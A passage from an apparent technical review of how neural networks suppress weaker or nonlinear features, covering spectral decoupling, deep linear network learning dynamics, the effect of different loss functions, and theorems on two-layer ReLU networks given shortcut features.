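| CelebA (hair colour) | 80.3% | 88.6% |
| Biased MNIST (digits with seven shortcuts) | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| GQA-OOD (questions about images) | 44.8% | 46.9% |

The gain on CelebA persisted with an 18-layer network, though in a single run. The penalty made no useful difference on Biased MNIST, where the digit sits in a grid and properties such as its colour, the background and the surrounding shapes each agree with it in 70% of the training images. Shrestha and colleagues chose settings by group-balanced validation accuracy, so their replication does not show how the penalty performs when the groups are unknown. In one experiment, *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) even tuned the four-value version on the test split.

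Whitening tests the theory's central idea with less reliance on tuning. Holstege and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the last layer of trained networks and chose the penalty weight without group labels. Whitening the activations before fitting raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and also helped on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which negation words are the shortcut. Equalising strengths helps when the shortcut is a strong direction in the activations, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be.

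### When the easy feature is perfect

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, objects that spectral decoupling needs data in which no single simple feature predicts the label perfectly. The thesis mentions this only in passing and tests a different remedy, but a short calculation supports it. In the earlier example, x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y. The loss and the penalty both depend on the weights only through the logit, so each pushes the two weights along the direction (1, 0.1). For every value of λ, the weights keep the ratio 10 to 1 and x₂ keeps its 1% share of the margin. The penalty stops the margin from growing but gives the weak feature no advantage.

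*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) found this kind of failure in an image network. Its training images are collages of four blocks, one of which is a handwritten digit, and each block predicts the label. The paper trained 32 networks with the penalty and tested them on sets that each isolate one block. Their best accuracy was 99.1% on the digit and between 49.8% and 50.7% on the other three blocks, which is chance. Without the penalty, the results were almost the same. The upper limit for each block came from networks trained on collages in which only that block was informative.

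Yet the penalty sometimes works even when the shortcut is perfect. In the shifted two-moons data, the horizontal coordinate alone separates the classes, but the penalty still made the network use the vertical coordinate too. *Continual Feature Selection* (2022) reports another case, in networks that learn from a sequence of tasks. When the shortcut agreed with the label in every training example, adding spectral decoupling greatly improved on rehearsal, which means retraining on stored examples from earlier tasks.

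Whether the penalty helps may depend more exactly on whether the easy feature can give every example a logit of about the same size. A network can turn a clear 0 or 1 into two nearly constant outputs, which leaves the penalty no uneven margins to correct. A straight boundary between the two moons cannot produce such constant outputs, because the points lie at different distances from it. An imperfect shortcut is also not sufficient for success, since all seven shortcuts in Biased MNIST failed on 30% of the training images and the penalty still did not help.

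## Deep linear networks: stronger signals are learned first

The 2021 theory gives no learning times, but an older model does. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations of a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. With two layers, the output is W₂W₁x. The network can compute only linear functions, so the model covers features that are hard to learn because their signal is weak, but not features that are hard because they need nonlinear computation. But both layers train, and each layer's gradient depends on the other's weights, so the hidden layer changes as it does in the feature-learning regime.

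### One equation for each signal

Saxe and colleagues assume squared error (half the squared difference between target and output), very small gradient steps, and inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Everything the network has to learn is then in one matrix, whose entries are the average products of each target with each input. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output, and its singular value s is its strength. For example, a network with two outputs whose targets are 3x₁ and x₂ has two modes, of strength 3 and 1. The 2021 theory decomposed a different matrix, so its features were directions in weight space.

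The solution also requires special starting weights. Each mode gets its own direction in the hidden layer, with a weight a leading into it and a weight b leading out, and the start is balanced, meaning a = b. The weights then follow

τa′ = b(s − ab) and τb′ = a(s − ab)

where τ sets the unit of time. The bracket is the error that remains in this mode. The factor in front of it is the other layer's weight, so a mode grows slowly while both weights are small. Writing u = ab for the amount of the mode that the network has learned gives

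τu′ = 2u(s − u)

This equation produces an S-shaped curve. From its starting value u₀, the mode first grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, then levels off at s. It reaches half its final size at time

(τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

For τ = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the learning time is 1.33 for the mode of strength 3 and 3.45 for the mode of strength 1. Smaller starting weights lengthen both times and widen the gap between them. For u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the times are 2.49 and 6.91.

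The ordering comes from depth. In a linear network with a single layer, trained on the same data from zero, each weight follows τw′ = s − w and reaches half its final size at 0.69, whatever its strength. A second layer makes growth proportional to what the network has already learned, and a stronger mode compounds faster. (This holds for gradient descent; some other optimisers remove the ordering.)

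### Late but not suppressed

At time 2.10, the strong mode has reached 99% of its final size and the weak one 6%. The equation for the weak mode does not contain the strength of the other, so without the first target, the weak mode would still take 3.45 units of time to reach half its final size. Saxe and colleagues write that such modes "do not compete, or even interact". Learning order alone is therefore not evidence of suppression, even though stopping training at time 2.10 would give learning curves that look just like those of a network that neglects a feature because it has learned an easier one.

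The result changes when two features predict the same label. For comparison, suppose first that the labels y₁ and y₂ are unrelated, the network has a separate output for each, and the inputs are x₁ = 3y₁ and x₂ = y₂. The inputs now have unequal variance, which changes the equation for the strong mode but not for the weak mode. With or without x₁, the contribution of x₂ to its output grows to the full size of y₂, reaching half that size at time 3.45.

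Now suppose both features encode the same label, with x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, and the network has one output. The average product of target and input is the single row (3, 1), so there is only one mode, which combines the two features. If training starts from small balanced weights along this direction, the effective weights on x₁ and x₂ stay in the ratio 3 to 1, so their contributions to the output stay in the ratio 9 to 1. Growth stops when the output equals y, with x₁ supplying 0.9 of it and x₂ supplying 0.1. If x₁ had been absent, x₂ would have supplied all of it.

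In this example, x₂ is suppressed even though it is not learned late. The combined mode reaches half its final size at time 0.91, when x₂ contributes 0.05 to the output. On its own, x₂ would have contributed only 0.006 by then. It learns faster alongside x₁ because x₁, the stronger feature, enlarges an outgoing weight that both features use. x₂ would have contributed more alone only after about 2.35 units of time. x₁ eventually holds x₂ back by removing most of the error they share.

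The 9 to 1 split lasts only because the two features are perfectly redundant. If x₁ has the wrong sign on 5% of the examples, the contributions start out at about 8 to 1 in favour of x₁, but squared error is lowest when x₂ supplies the whole output. The network moves slowly to that minimum, so its use of x₂ is delayed rather than permanently reduced.

Modes with separate targets can still compete for hidden units. A linear network with one hidden unit and the targets 3x₁ and x₂ learns only the strong mode, although it could learn the weak one if the strong one were absent. This is the most severe form of suppression, but it is not gradient starvation, because the error in the weak mode never shrinks. A milder competition occurs when training starts from random weights, where the modes overlap in the hidden layer and extra terms in the equations couple them. In simulations by Saxe and colleagues,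 this coupling delayed learning beyond the time the formula predicts. The learning curves for a network with tanh units, whose outputs flatten out for large inputs, resembled those of the linear network.

### How special the starting weights are

For whole layers, balance means W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. The two matrices then have the same nonzero singular values and use the same directions in the hidden layer. The solution also requires those directions to match the modes of the data from the start, with the right sign. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (2024) calls this a very strong assumption.

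Small random weights satisfy neither condition exactly, but training brings them close. For a single mode, a² − b² stays constant under very small gradient steps. If both weights start near zero, this difference stays tiny while the weights grow, so it soon hardly matters. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same effect in deeper networks, where the singular values of all the layers rise together while the corresponding directions approximately align.

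Networks are usually trained on small random batches of examples, which adds noise to the gradient. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer linear network to reproduce a matrix with five singular values. The network learned the values from largest to smallest with or without this noise, but learned each one more slowly with it. Their theory assumes balanced and aligned weights, but its qualitative predictions also held in experiments that enforced neither condition.

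### From one saddle point to the next

After a linear network has learned its strongest mode, the loss can stay almost flat until the next mode grows. The weights are then near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) argues that fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks can all learn by moving from one saddle point to another.

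Their argument begins with a narrow network that has reached its best solution. A wider network can reproduce that solution by copying one hidden unit and dividing the outgoing weight between the two copies. The output is unchanged and the gradient is still zero, but the wider network can usually do better, so this point is typically a saddle. Two units with equal weights also receive equal gradients and stay equal, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time during training. In ReLU networks, the weights only need to be proportional. During each stage, the network starts using one or a few more effective units and approaches the best solution available with that number.

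In this theory, a function is therefore "simple" if it needs few units, where a unit may be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. This measure of simplicity, one of several in the literature, counts modes in a linear network and kinks in the function in a ReLU network. It does not depend on a feature's strength or predictive power.

Strength still determines the order of the stages in linear networks. Suppose the two strongest directions have strengths s₁ and s₂, and the random starting weights have size ε. By the time the weights along the strongest direction reach a size of about 1, those along the next are only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For strengths 3 and 1 and ε = 0.001, that is about 0.01. Differences in the starting weights can also cause stages. In linear attention, which omits the usual softmax step, the head that starts with the largest weights outgrows the others.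 Making all the strengths equal removes the later plateaus in a linear network but only shortens them in linear attention.

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of learning. First, the weights must start close to a configuration in which the network behaves like one too narrow to fit the data. Second, when the weights leave each saddle, they must stay close to a configuration with only a few more effective units. Large random weights generally violate the first condition. Networks with tanh units can violate the second because, although small initial weights line up along one direction, as in a linear network, nothing then keeps the network equivalent to one with a single unit.

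Linear networks with a single output are another exception. One hidden unit can express any function they compute, so their only saddle is at zero. The theory therefore predicts no separate stages for the example with x₁ = 3y and x₂ = y, where the two features rose together. A linear network with one logit can still suppress a weak feature without stopping at an intermediate saddle.

When a network learns in several stages, the error left at the end of one stage drives the next. Near each saddle, the matrix that governs growth no longer contains the output directions that the network has already fitted. Removing these directions does not weaken the next mode if that mode has its own output direction and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance. In other cases the removal can have a large effect, as in linear networks with two input branches, where a saddle may correspond to using only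 one type of input.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of handwritten digits, using two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units and one output per digit. The loss fell in two abrupt drops, and a singular value of the first-layer weights grew during each drop. The plateau between the drops was longer for pairs that are harder to tell apart. In the linear network, the singular value that governs the plateau's length is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5. The results support the predicted timing in a small nonlinear network as well. No run removed the earlier mode, so the experiment did not test suppression.

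The mathematics is also incomplete. The theory's results about saddles and equivalent narrow networks apply at any depth, but its analysis of training covers only two layers and is partly heuristic. According to Zhang and colleagues, the whole sequence of saddles has been proved only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own separate chain of weights, and only in the limit of small starting weights. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) cites formal results for a somewhat wider range of networks, but also describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

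### Checking for balance in ordinary networks

Yunis looked for balance in four kinds of network, trained mostly with settings from earlier work: an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator (UNet), a speech recogniser (LSTM) and a language model (Transformer). If two neighbouring layers are balanced, the main output directions of one match the main input directions of the next. These directions did not match at the start of training. The strongest ones became weakly aligned soon afterwards, but the alignment then faded. The clearest exception was the Transformer's query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them.

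The failure is not universal. In a smaller fully connected network trained on correct labels, Yunis found strong alignment between middle layers throughout training, even without weight decay. In another set of runs, alignment increased with the learning rate. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) had derived a similar effect for linear networks, where sufficiently large gradient steps shrink the mismatch between layers. However, the alignment measure compares weight matrices directly, and Yunis cautions that the meaning of this comparison is unclear when a nonlinearity lies between them.

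The largest singular values of the weight matrices still grew disproportionately in all four networks, even though the balance that explains this growth in linear networks was missing. Effective rank, which is low when a few singular values dominate a matrix, fell in nearly every layer. The large values also mattered for performance, since deleting the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last left the loss close to that of the full network. Weight decay strengthened the trend, so some of it may come from the penalty rather than from the way layers multiply.

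These measurements do not show that the networks learned the strongest features of the data first. In the model of Saxe and colleagues, s measures a correlation between inputs and targets, and each mode of the data has a matching direction in the weights. Without balance and alignment, a large singular value in one layer may not correspond to any single feature. A comparison with random labels does connect the weights to the data. The smaller network fitted both correct and random labels without error, but its inner layers had much lower effective rank when it was trained on the correct labels. Yunis suggests that the lower rank reflects structure shared within the true classes, which random labels lack.

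If ordinary networks are not balanced, their unequal growth needs another explanation. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) proposes one for networks in which the on–off pattern of the hidden units stays fixed. Multiplying many random matrices spreads the singular values of their product far apart, and the dominant directions then align across the product. From these two properties, the paper derives nearly the same growth law as for a balanced linear network. Like the 2018 model of gradient starvation, it does not cover hidden units that switch on or off during training.

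## The same two features under different loss functions

The two models of gradient starvation use cross-entropy, and the deep linear networks use squared error. Suppression occurred in both settings, so it cannot be specific to cross-entropy. But the choice of loss affects how severe the suppression is and whether further training can undo it.

Suppose an easy feature has already brought an example to the logit margin m. The table gives the residual left for a second feature under five losses. Logistic loss is cross-entropy for two classes, and the polynomial loss is an example from *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (Ji, Dudík and colleagues, 2020). A negative residual means that gradient descent pushes the margin back down.

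| Loss | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Exponential, e^(−m) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared, (1 − m)²/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 |
| Polynomial, 1/(1 + m) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.028 | 0.0083 |

Hinge loss gives the full gradient up to a margin of 1 and none after that. The gradient of squared error shrinks to zero as the margin approaches its target of 1, then reverses beyond it. The gradient of logistic loss never reaches zero, but once the margin is large, each further unit of margin divides the residual by about 2.7. The residual of the polynomial loss falls faster at first. At a margin of 1, it has fallen by three quarters, while that of logistic loss has fallen by less than half. The polynomial loss has the larger fraction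 of its starting residual left only beyond a margin of about 4. At a margin of 10, its residual is 121 times smaller than at the start, while that of logistic loss is 11,000 times smaller.

### One error shared by two features

The features are again x₁ = y and x₂ = 0.1y, and both weights start at zero. Under every loss in the table, x₂ supplies 1% of the margin, as it did under cross-entropy. The next table gives the margin that x₂ supplies after 151 units of training time, when the joint margin under logistic loss reaches 5.

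| Loss | x₂ trained alone | x₂ trained alongside x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Hinge | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Squared | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Polynomial | 0.77 | 0.07 |

The weaker feature is suppressed under all five losses, most severely under the two that stop decreasing at a margin of 1. Suppression requires only that both features can reduce the same error and that the stronger one reduces it first.

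*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* solves the training equations for hinge loss as well as cross-entropy. If a class makes up half the data and consists of a single input of length 1, and the two layers start balanced, the logit under hinge loss is

u(t) = min(1, u₀eᵗ)

Under hinge loss, the network's logit grows exponentially up to the margin and then stops. Under cross-entropy, it eventually grows only like the logarithm of time. Starting from u₀ = 0.01, the logit reaches a margin of 1 at time 4.6 under hinge loss. For cross-entropy, the paper's equation gives times of 10.5 for a margin of 1, about 50 for a margin of 5 and about 2,500 for a margin of 10.

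The paper derives starvation only for cross-entropy, but its model of fur and teeth is easy to solve for the other losses if the outgoing weight z is held at 1. Suppose teeth appear in a tenth of the bear photographs. Under hinge loss, those photographs stop contributing to training when the response to fur is 0.91 and the response to teeth is 0.09. The photographs with fur alone then raise the response to fur to 1, while the response to teeth stays at 0.09. Squared error is lowest when fur supplies the whole margin, so the response to teeth rises briefly and then falls back to zero. Without the fur, both losses would bring the response to teeth to 1. In this model, hinge loss and squared error suppress the rare feature permanently, while cross-entropy only delays it.

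These results qualify the claim in *Gradient Starvation* that starvation is "naturally expected with cross-entropy loss" and that theories built on squared error do not readily carry over. The claim holds for the paper's definition of starvation, but not for suppression in general. The best-known suppression theorem for two-layer ReLU networks, by Shah and colleagues, uses hinge loss rather than cross-entropy.

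Under squared error, a common feature can also hold back a rare one through noise. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study linear networks on data that form clusters, where examples that fit the shortcut make up the largest clusters. If the cluster centres are perpendicular, the trained network gives the direction of each centre a weight of size

πμ/(v + πμ²)

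where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ the distance of its centre from the origin and v the average variance within clusters. Suppose there are two clusters with 45% of the data each and two with 5% each, and let μ = 1 and v = 0.25. The weights are then 0.64 for the large clusters and 0.17 for the small ones. If the large clusters were removed, the small ones would get 0.67.

The large clusters affect a small cluster's formula only by reducing its share of the data and changing the average variance. Because the large clusters' examples are noisy, any weight on the small cluster's direction adds to the loss, and this penalty does not shrink during training. As v approaches zero, all four weights approach 1. Lim and colleagues found the same dependence on variance in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in a plane. With little variance, the decision boundary depended only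 on the clusters' positions, and with more variance it tilted in favour of the larger clusters. Because this suppression occurs without a vanishing residual, it is not gradient starvation.

### Finite targets for the logit

A penalty on squared logits, the remedy called spectral decoupling, gives logistic loss a finite target too. With a penalty of (λ/2)m², the margin settles where the loss's push equals the penalty's pull:

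1/(1 + e^m) = λm

For λ = 0.01, the penalty's pull and the cross-entropy's push balance at m ≈ 3.36. At a margin of 5, the pull is 0.05 and the push is only 0.0067, so the penalised loss resembles squared error more than ordinary cross-entropy.

Label smoothing changes the labels so that the target probability of the correct class is 1 − α/2 in a two-class problem, instead of 1. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.95, which corresponds to a margin of log 19, or about 2.94.

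If the easy feature can bring every example to the target, no residual remains to make the network learn other features. A finite target may even make a second feature harmful. If the easy feature has the same size on every example and the second one varies, adding the second spreads the margins around the target, and the loss rises on both sides of it. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove a result of this kind for linear classifiers trained with label smoothing. As the variance of the steadier feature shrinks to zero, so does the best classifier's weight on the more variable one. With ordinary cross-entropy and weight decay, by contrast, at least half of the squared weight goes to the more variable feature if it separates the classes by a wider gap.

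They tested this by training logistic regression to tell small photographs of aeroplanes from those of cars. They replaced the red value of the top-left pixel with 0.1y in the training images but not in the test images. Test error was high at every strength of label smoothing from 0 to 0.75, but much lower at every nonzero amount of weight decay they tried. A strength of 0 is ordinary cross-entropy, so the error was already high without label smoothing, and adding it didn't fix the problem. The pixel's signal is so weak that reaching a margin of 2.94 takes a weight of about 29, which weight decay penalizes heavily and label smoothing doesn't penalize at all. A two-layer ReLU network showed the same pattern on handwritten digits with faint background colours that matched the class in training and were reassigned at test time.

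Which of two features is easier therefore depends on the loss. Weight decay favours the rest of the image, which is a stronger feature than the pixel, whereas a finite target favours whichever feature gives the most even margins. A shortcut that sometimes fails cannot give even margins by itself. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this to explain why penalising logits can help against imperfect shortcuts. However, Lim and colleagues show that larger clusters can still dominate the decision boundary under the logit penalty.

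### When the shortcut is sometimes wrong

With a perfect easy feature, suppression comes from the shared error, and the tail of the loss mainly affects its size. The tail has a larger effect when the shortcut fails on some examples, because it determines how much those examples count late in training. Suppose the shortcut x₁ agrees with the label on 95% of examples, the core feature x₂ = y is always right, and both have the same strength. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent in very small steps gives these results:

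| Loss | Weight on the shortcut, relative to the core feature |
|---|---|
| Hinge | Falls to zero at time 10 |
| Squared | Below 1% by time 40 |
| Logistic | Tends to zero, but is still 10% after five million units of time |
| Polynomial | Settles at about 45% |

Under logistic loss, the shortcut's weight approaches 1.47 and stays there, while the core feature's weight grows like the logarithm of time. Larger residuals late in training do not necessarily help the neglected feature. The polynomial loss has the largest residuals at high margins but does worst, because the many examples on which the shortcut is right each keep a noticeable residual even at a large margin, and together they continue to push the shortcut's weight up indefinitely.

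This matches a general result by Ji and colleagues for linear classifiers on separable data. Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction under any loss with an exponential tail, such as logistic loss, but may converge to a different direction under a polynomial tail. For the loss m^(−b), they construct datasets of n examples where the best possible margin stays constant as n grows, but the margin gradient descent reaches shrinks like n^(−1/(b+1)), or 1/√n for b = 1.

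The maximum-margin direction ignores the shortcut in the two-feature example, but Puli and colleagues prove that it can favour the shortcut when the inputs contain enough noise for a model to memorise the examples that the shortcut misclassifies.

One advantage of a polynomial tail is that the network continues to respond to how heavily each example counts. In the two-feature example, counting each exception 19 times brings the shortcut's weight to exactly zero. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) studies such reweighting, known as importance weighting. On separable data, it changes the direction that a linear classifier finally reaches if the loss has a polynomial tail, but not if the tail is exponential. For a problem in which one class is much rarer in training than at test time, Wang and colleagues prove that a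 suitably weighted polynomial loss can bring the test error to zero as the data grow, while the maximum-margin classifier still errs at least an eighth of the time.

They also trained image networks well past the point of fitting every training example. One of their two datasets was a 2% sample of CelebA, whose smallest group had 33 images. Weighting helped the polynomial loss on both datasets but had little effect on cross-entropy. The two weighted losses differed by up to nine percentage points in test accuracy. When they stopped training early, weighting helped cross-entropy too, so the difference between the losses' tails matters most in long training. The weights require knowing each CelebA image's group, and in their simulation the polynomial loss had a large test error without weights.

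Focal loss would give a second feature even less gradient than cross-entropy does from examples the network already classifies well using the easy feature. It multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability given to the correct class. *Are All Losses Created Equal* (2022) describes it as focusing less on examples that are already well classified. Its tail is exponential and steeper than that of cross-entropy, although *Importance Tempering* (2022) lists it among the losses with polynomial tails. With γ = 2, the residual falls from 0.30 at a margin of 0 to 0.0000009 at a margin of 5.

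In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result for a nonlinear core feature in which the shrinking logistic residual does matter. They train a two-layer ReLU network on d binary inputs, where the label is the exclusive-or of two inputs and a third input is the shortcut. The shortcut's weights first grow exponentially while the margins are small. Every loss in the first table has a nearly constant residual at very small margins, so this early lead probably does not depend on the loss's tail. Large margins on the majority examples then slow all learning, and the exclusive-or signal stays suppressed.

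If the network trains for long enough that it would have learned the exclusive-or had the shortcut been absent, its final accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. The proof of the later phase requires the minority's share of the data to shrink faster than 1/log d. When that share stays fixed, minority examples continue to contribute to the gradient, and LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the exclusive-or while retaining the shortcut.

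## Two-layer networks given a linear and a nonlinear feature

In the 2018 model and in deep linear networks, the neglected feature was rarer or weaker than the easy one, but a linear function could extract either. A feature such as shape is instead hard because no weighted sum of pixels can compute it. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units is about the simplest that can learn a nonlinear feature, and researchers have proved several results about what such a network learns when it can also use a linear one.

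### A line and a slab

The theorem by Shah and colleagues concerns data with d input coordinates. The first, x₁, equals the label y. The second, x₂, is called a 3-slab. It is +1 or −1 with equal probability when y = 1, and 0 when y = −1, so separating the classes by x₂ takes two thresholds, one on each side of zero. The remaining coordinates are Gaussian noise. Either x₁ or x₂ alone is enough to classify every example.

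The network has k hidden units with outgoing weights v fixed at ±1/√k, and only the incoming weights are trained, using hinge loss. After about 4/η steps of size η, each on a large fresh batch, the weights on the linear feature x₁ have size close to 2/√k. The weights on the slab feature x₂ are at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d), the same bound as for a typical weight on pure noise. The weights on x₁ are therefore larger by a factor of order √d, up to logarithms, and those on x₂ have barely moved from their random starting values. The network still classifies new data almost perfectly.

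Averaged over the data, x₂ has no correlation with the label, because its positive and negative values cancel. A ReLU unit can learn it only by responding more often to one sign than to the other. Let w₁ and w₂ be a unit's weights on the two features, r the length of its weight vector on the noise coordinates, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Up to sampling error, and as long as w₂ is small, the downhill pushes are

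on w₁: v/2

on w₂: (v/4) [Φ((w₁ + w₂)/r) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/r)]

The bracket compares how often the unit responds to positive examples with x₂ = 1 and with x₂ = −1. It starts close to zero because w₂ is small, and loses most of its remaining size as w₁ grows, because once w₁ is much larger than r, the unit responds to nearly all positive examples or to almost none, whatever the sign of x₂. At w₁ = 4r, the push on a small w₂ is about 3,000 times weaker than at w₁ = 0.

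This mechanism is not gradient starvation. The proof shows that every example's margin stays below 1 during the run, so under hinge loss every residual keeps its full value of 1. The other factor in the gradient, which depends on the feature, shrinks instead. The theorem does not analyse training without x₁, but the formula suggests that if w₁ stayed near zero, the push on w₂ would remain proportional to w₂, and the slab weight would at first grow exponentially in units with a positive outgoing weight.

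The theorem covers a very short training run, whose number of steps does not grow with d. The run ends when the margins are just under 1, before the gradient vanishes. The theorem also assumes between cd² and d^α/c training examples, for a constant c and some α > 2. The lower limit keeps sampling error from moving the slab weight.

The constants in the proof are far more restrictive than this statement suggests. They require more than 10³⁰⁰ input coordinates, while the synthetic data in the paper's experiments usually have 50. The theorem is therefore best read as describing the mechanism. The experiments, including those that join MNIST digits to CIFAR photographs, provide the evidence that the effect is large in practice.

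### An exclusive-or and a linear shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers with logistic loss and follow training for much longer. In their exclusive-or data, every input is +1 or −1 and the label is y = −x₁x₂, the smallest case of a parity function. The shortcut x₃ equals y with probability ρ, and the other inputs are noise. Four hidden units are enough to compute the label exactly, as (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)/2.

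At the start of training, a unit's outgoing weight and its weight on the shortcut may have opposite signs. Training aligns the two signs in a first phase of about √(log d/d)/η steps, where η is the step size. The shortcut weight then grows geometrically for about log log d/η steps. By the end of this second phase, the sign of x₃ alone determines the network's output on typical examples.

The exclusive-or weights also grow geometrically during these two phases, at a comparable rate, so nothing suppresses them yet. They lag behind the shortcut because their initial gradient is smaller by a factor of about √d. The shortcut correlates with the label, so it receives a gradient even when its own weight is near zero.

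Suppression begins in the third phase, which takes up most of the run. Let m be the typical margin on the majority, the examples on which the shortcut is right. In each step, the shortcut weight grows in proportion to

ρ − 1/(1 + e^(−m))

The growth slows as m rises and would stop at m = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), the best margin for a classifier that uses only the shortcut. The shrinking residual also introduces the factor e^(−m) into the bound on the growth of the exclusive-or weights, and this part of the explanation is gradient starvation.

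The effect found in the slab data also occurs here. The exclusive-or influences a unit's weights only through examples that bring the unit close to its threshold, where the exclusive-or can determine whether the unit responds. A large weight on the linear feature makes such examples rare. The linear feature therefore hinders learning of the exclusive-or both by lowering the loss and by determining which examples each unit responds to.

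The proof requires the margin m to keep rising until it reaches about log log d. This is why the minority's share must shrink faster than 1/log d, a condition LaBonte and Muthukumar call maximal correlation. The suppression is exponential in the margin, but the margin grows very slowly with d. When d is one million, log log d is only 2.6, and at that margin the residual is 0.07, about a seventh of its starting value.

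The comparison with training on the exclusive-or alone is also approximate. An earlier theorem gives the benchmark for that training, a learning time of order log d/η. With moderately small initial weights, the new theorem covers a run shorter than this by a factor of log log d. With much smaller initial weights it covers the full time, but LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that such small weights slow the learning of the exclusive-or even further. The result still goes beyond the slab theorem, which has no such benchmark.

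### When the shortcut keeps failing

If ρ stays fixed as d grows, the margin can overshoot the value at which the shortcut weight stops growing, and the weight then shrinks. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with 100 inputs, ten hidden units and fresh batches of 5,000 examples. When the minority was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several units learned the exclusive-or at around step 500. These units had small shortcut weights, as one would expect if a large shortcut weight stops a unit from learning the exclusive-or. The other units kept the shortcut. A larger minority led more units to learn the exclusive-or, and with a large enough minority, the network eventually classified both majority and minority examples perfectly.

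There is no full proof for this case, but a simplified model with one representative unit gives an estimate of the delay. Suppose the shortcut has reached its equilibrium margin, m* = log(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The exclusive-or weight then grows exponentially at the rate

2ρ(1 − ρ) × m*

The factor 2ρ(1 − ρ) is the average residual of the best classifier that uses only the shortcut. The next table applies the formula to an exclusive-or weight that starts at 0.001. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

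| ρ | Average residual | Growth rate | Time until the exclusive-or overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 18 |
| 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.28 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.014 | 571 |

In this model, suppression only delays learning if exceptions occur at any fixed rate, though the delay is long when they are rare. The formula is less useful for weak shortcuts. As ρ drops below about 0.82, the rate falls again because the model sets the unit's outgoing weight equal to its shortcut weight, and a weak shortcut leaves both small. A real network could increase the outgoing weight by learning the exclusive-or.

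### If training converges

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) examines what a network does with a perfect linear feature after unlimited training, which neither theorem covers. It considers a broad family of datasets whose coordinates are independent of one another once the label is known. One coordinate separates the classes linearly, with every example at least γ from zero. None of the other coordinates separates them linearly, but at least one does so nonlinearly, as the slab does.

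Their main theorem concerns an infinitely wide network in the feature-learning regime, trained with cross-entropy. If γ ≥ 1 and training converges, then under some further technical conditions the final network is proportional to

ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(−γx₁ + 1)

Every hidden unit has zero weight on every coordinate except x₁, so the hidden layer contains no information about the nonlinear features beyond what x₁ provides. A companion result shows that a network trained without x₁ relies on the other coordinates, so the presence of the linear feature prevents the network from using them.

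The proof uses an earlier theorem that such a network, if it converges, reaches the largest logit margin possible for a given size of weights. Putting weight on a slab coordinate helps a unit on positive examples with one sign of the slab and hurts it on those with the other, so that weight is mostly wasted. Shah and colleagues had assumed that a large-margin network would use both features equally. They measured the margin as distance in input space, where using both features does move the boundary further from the data. Cross-entropy training instead maximises the logit margin, which can be largest when the network ignores the slab.

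The theorem assumes convergence and gives no estimate of how long it takes. The condition γ ≥ 1 matters because, with a smaller γ, both units in the formula would respond to the examples nearest the boundary and partly cancel each other, so this network would no longer be the obvious optimum.

For the linearised regime, Morwani and colleagues prove a weaker result about one dataset, with x₁ = γy and d − 1 slab coordinates. If γ is at least 7 but small compared with √d, and d is large enough, the predicted label depends only on x₁, though the slabs may still affect the size of the logit. So the hidden layers do not have to change for a linear feature to dominate, although in this proof the feature must be at least seven times as strong as each slab.

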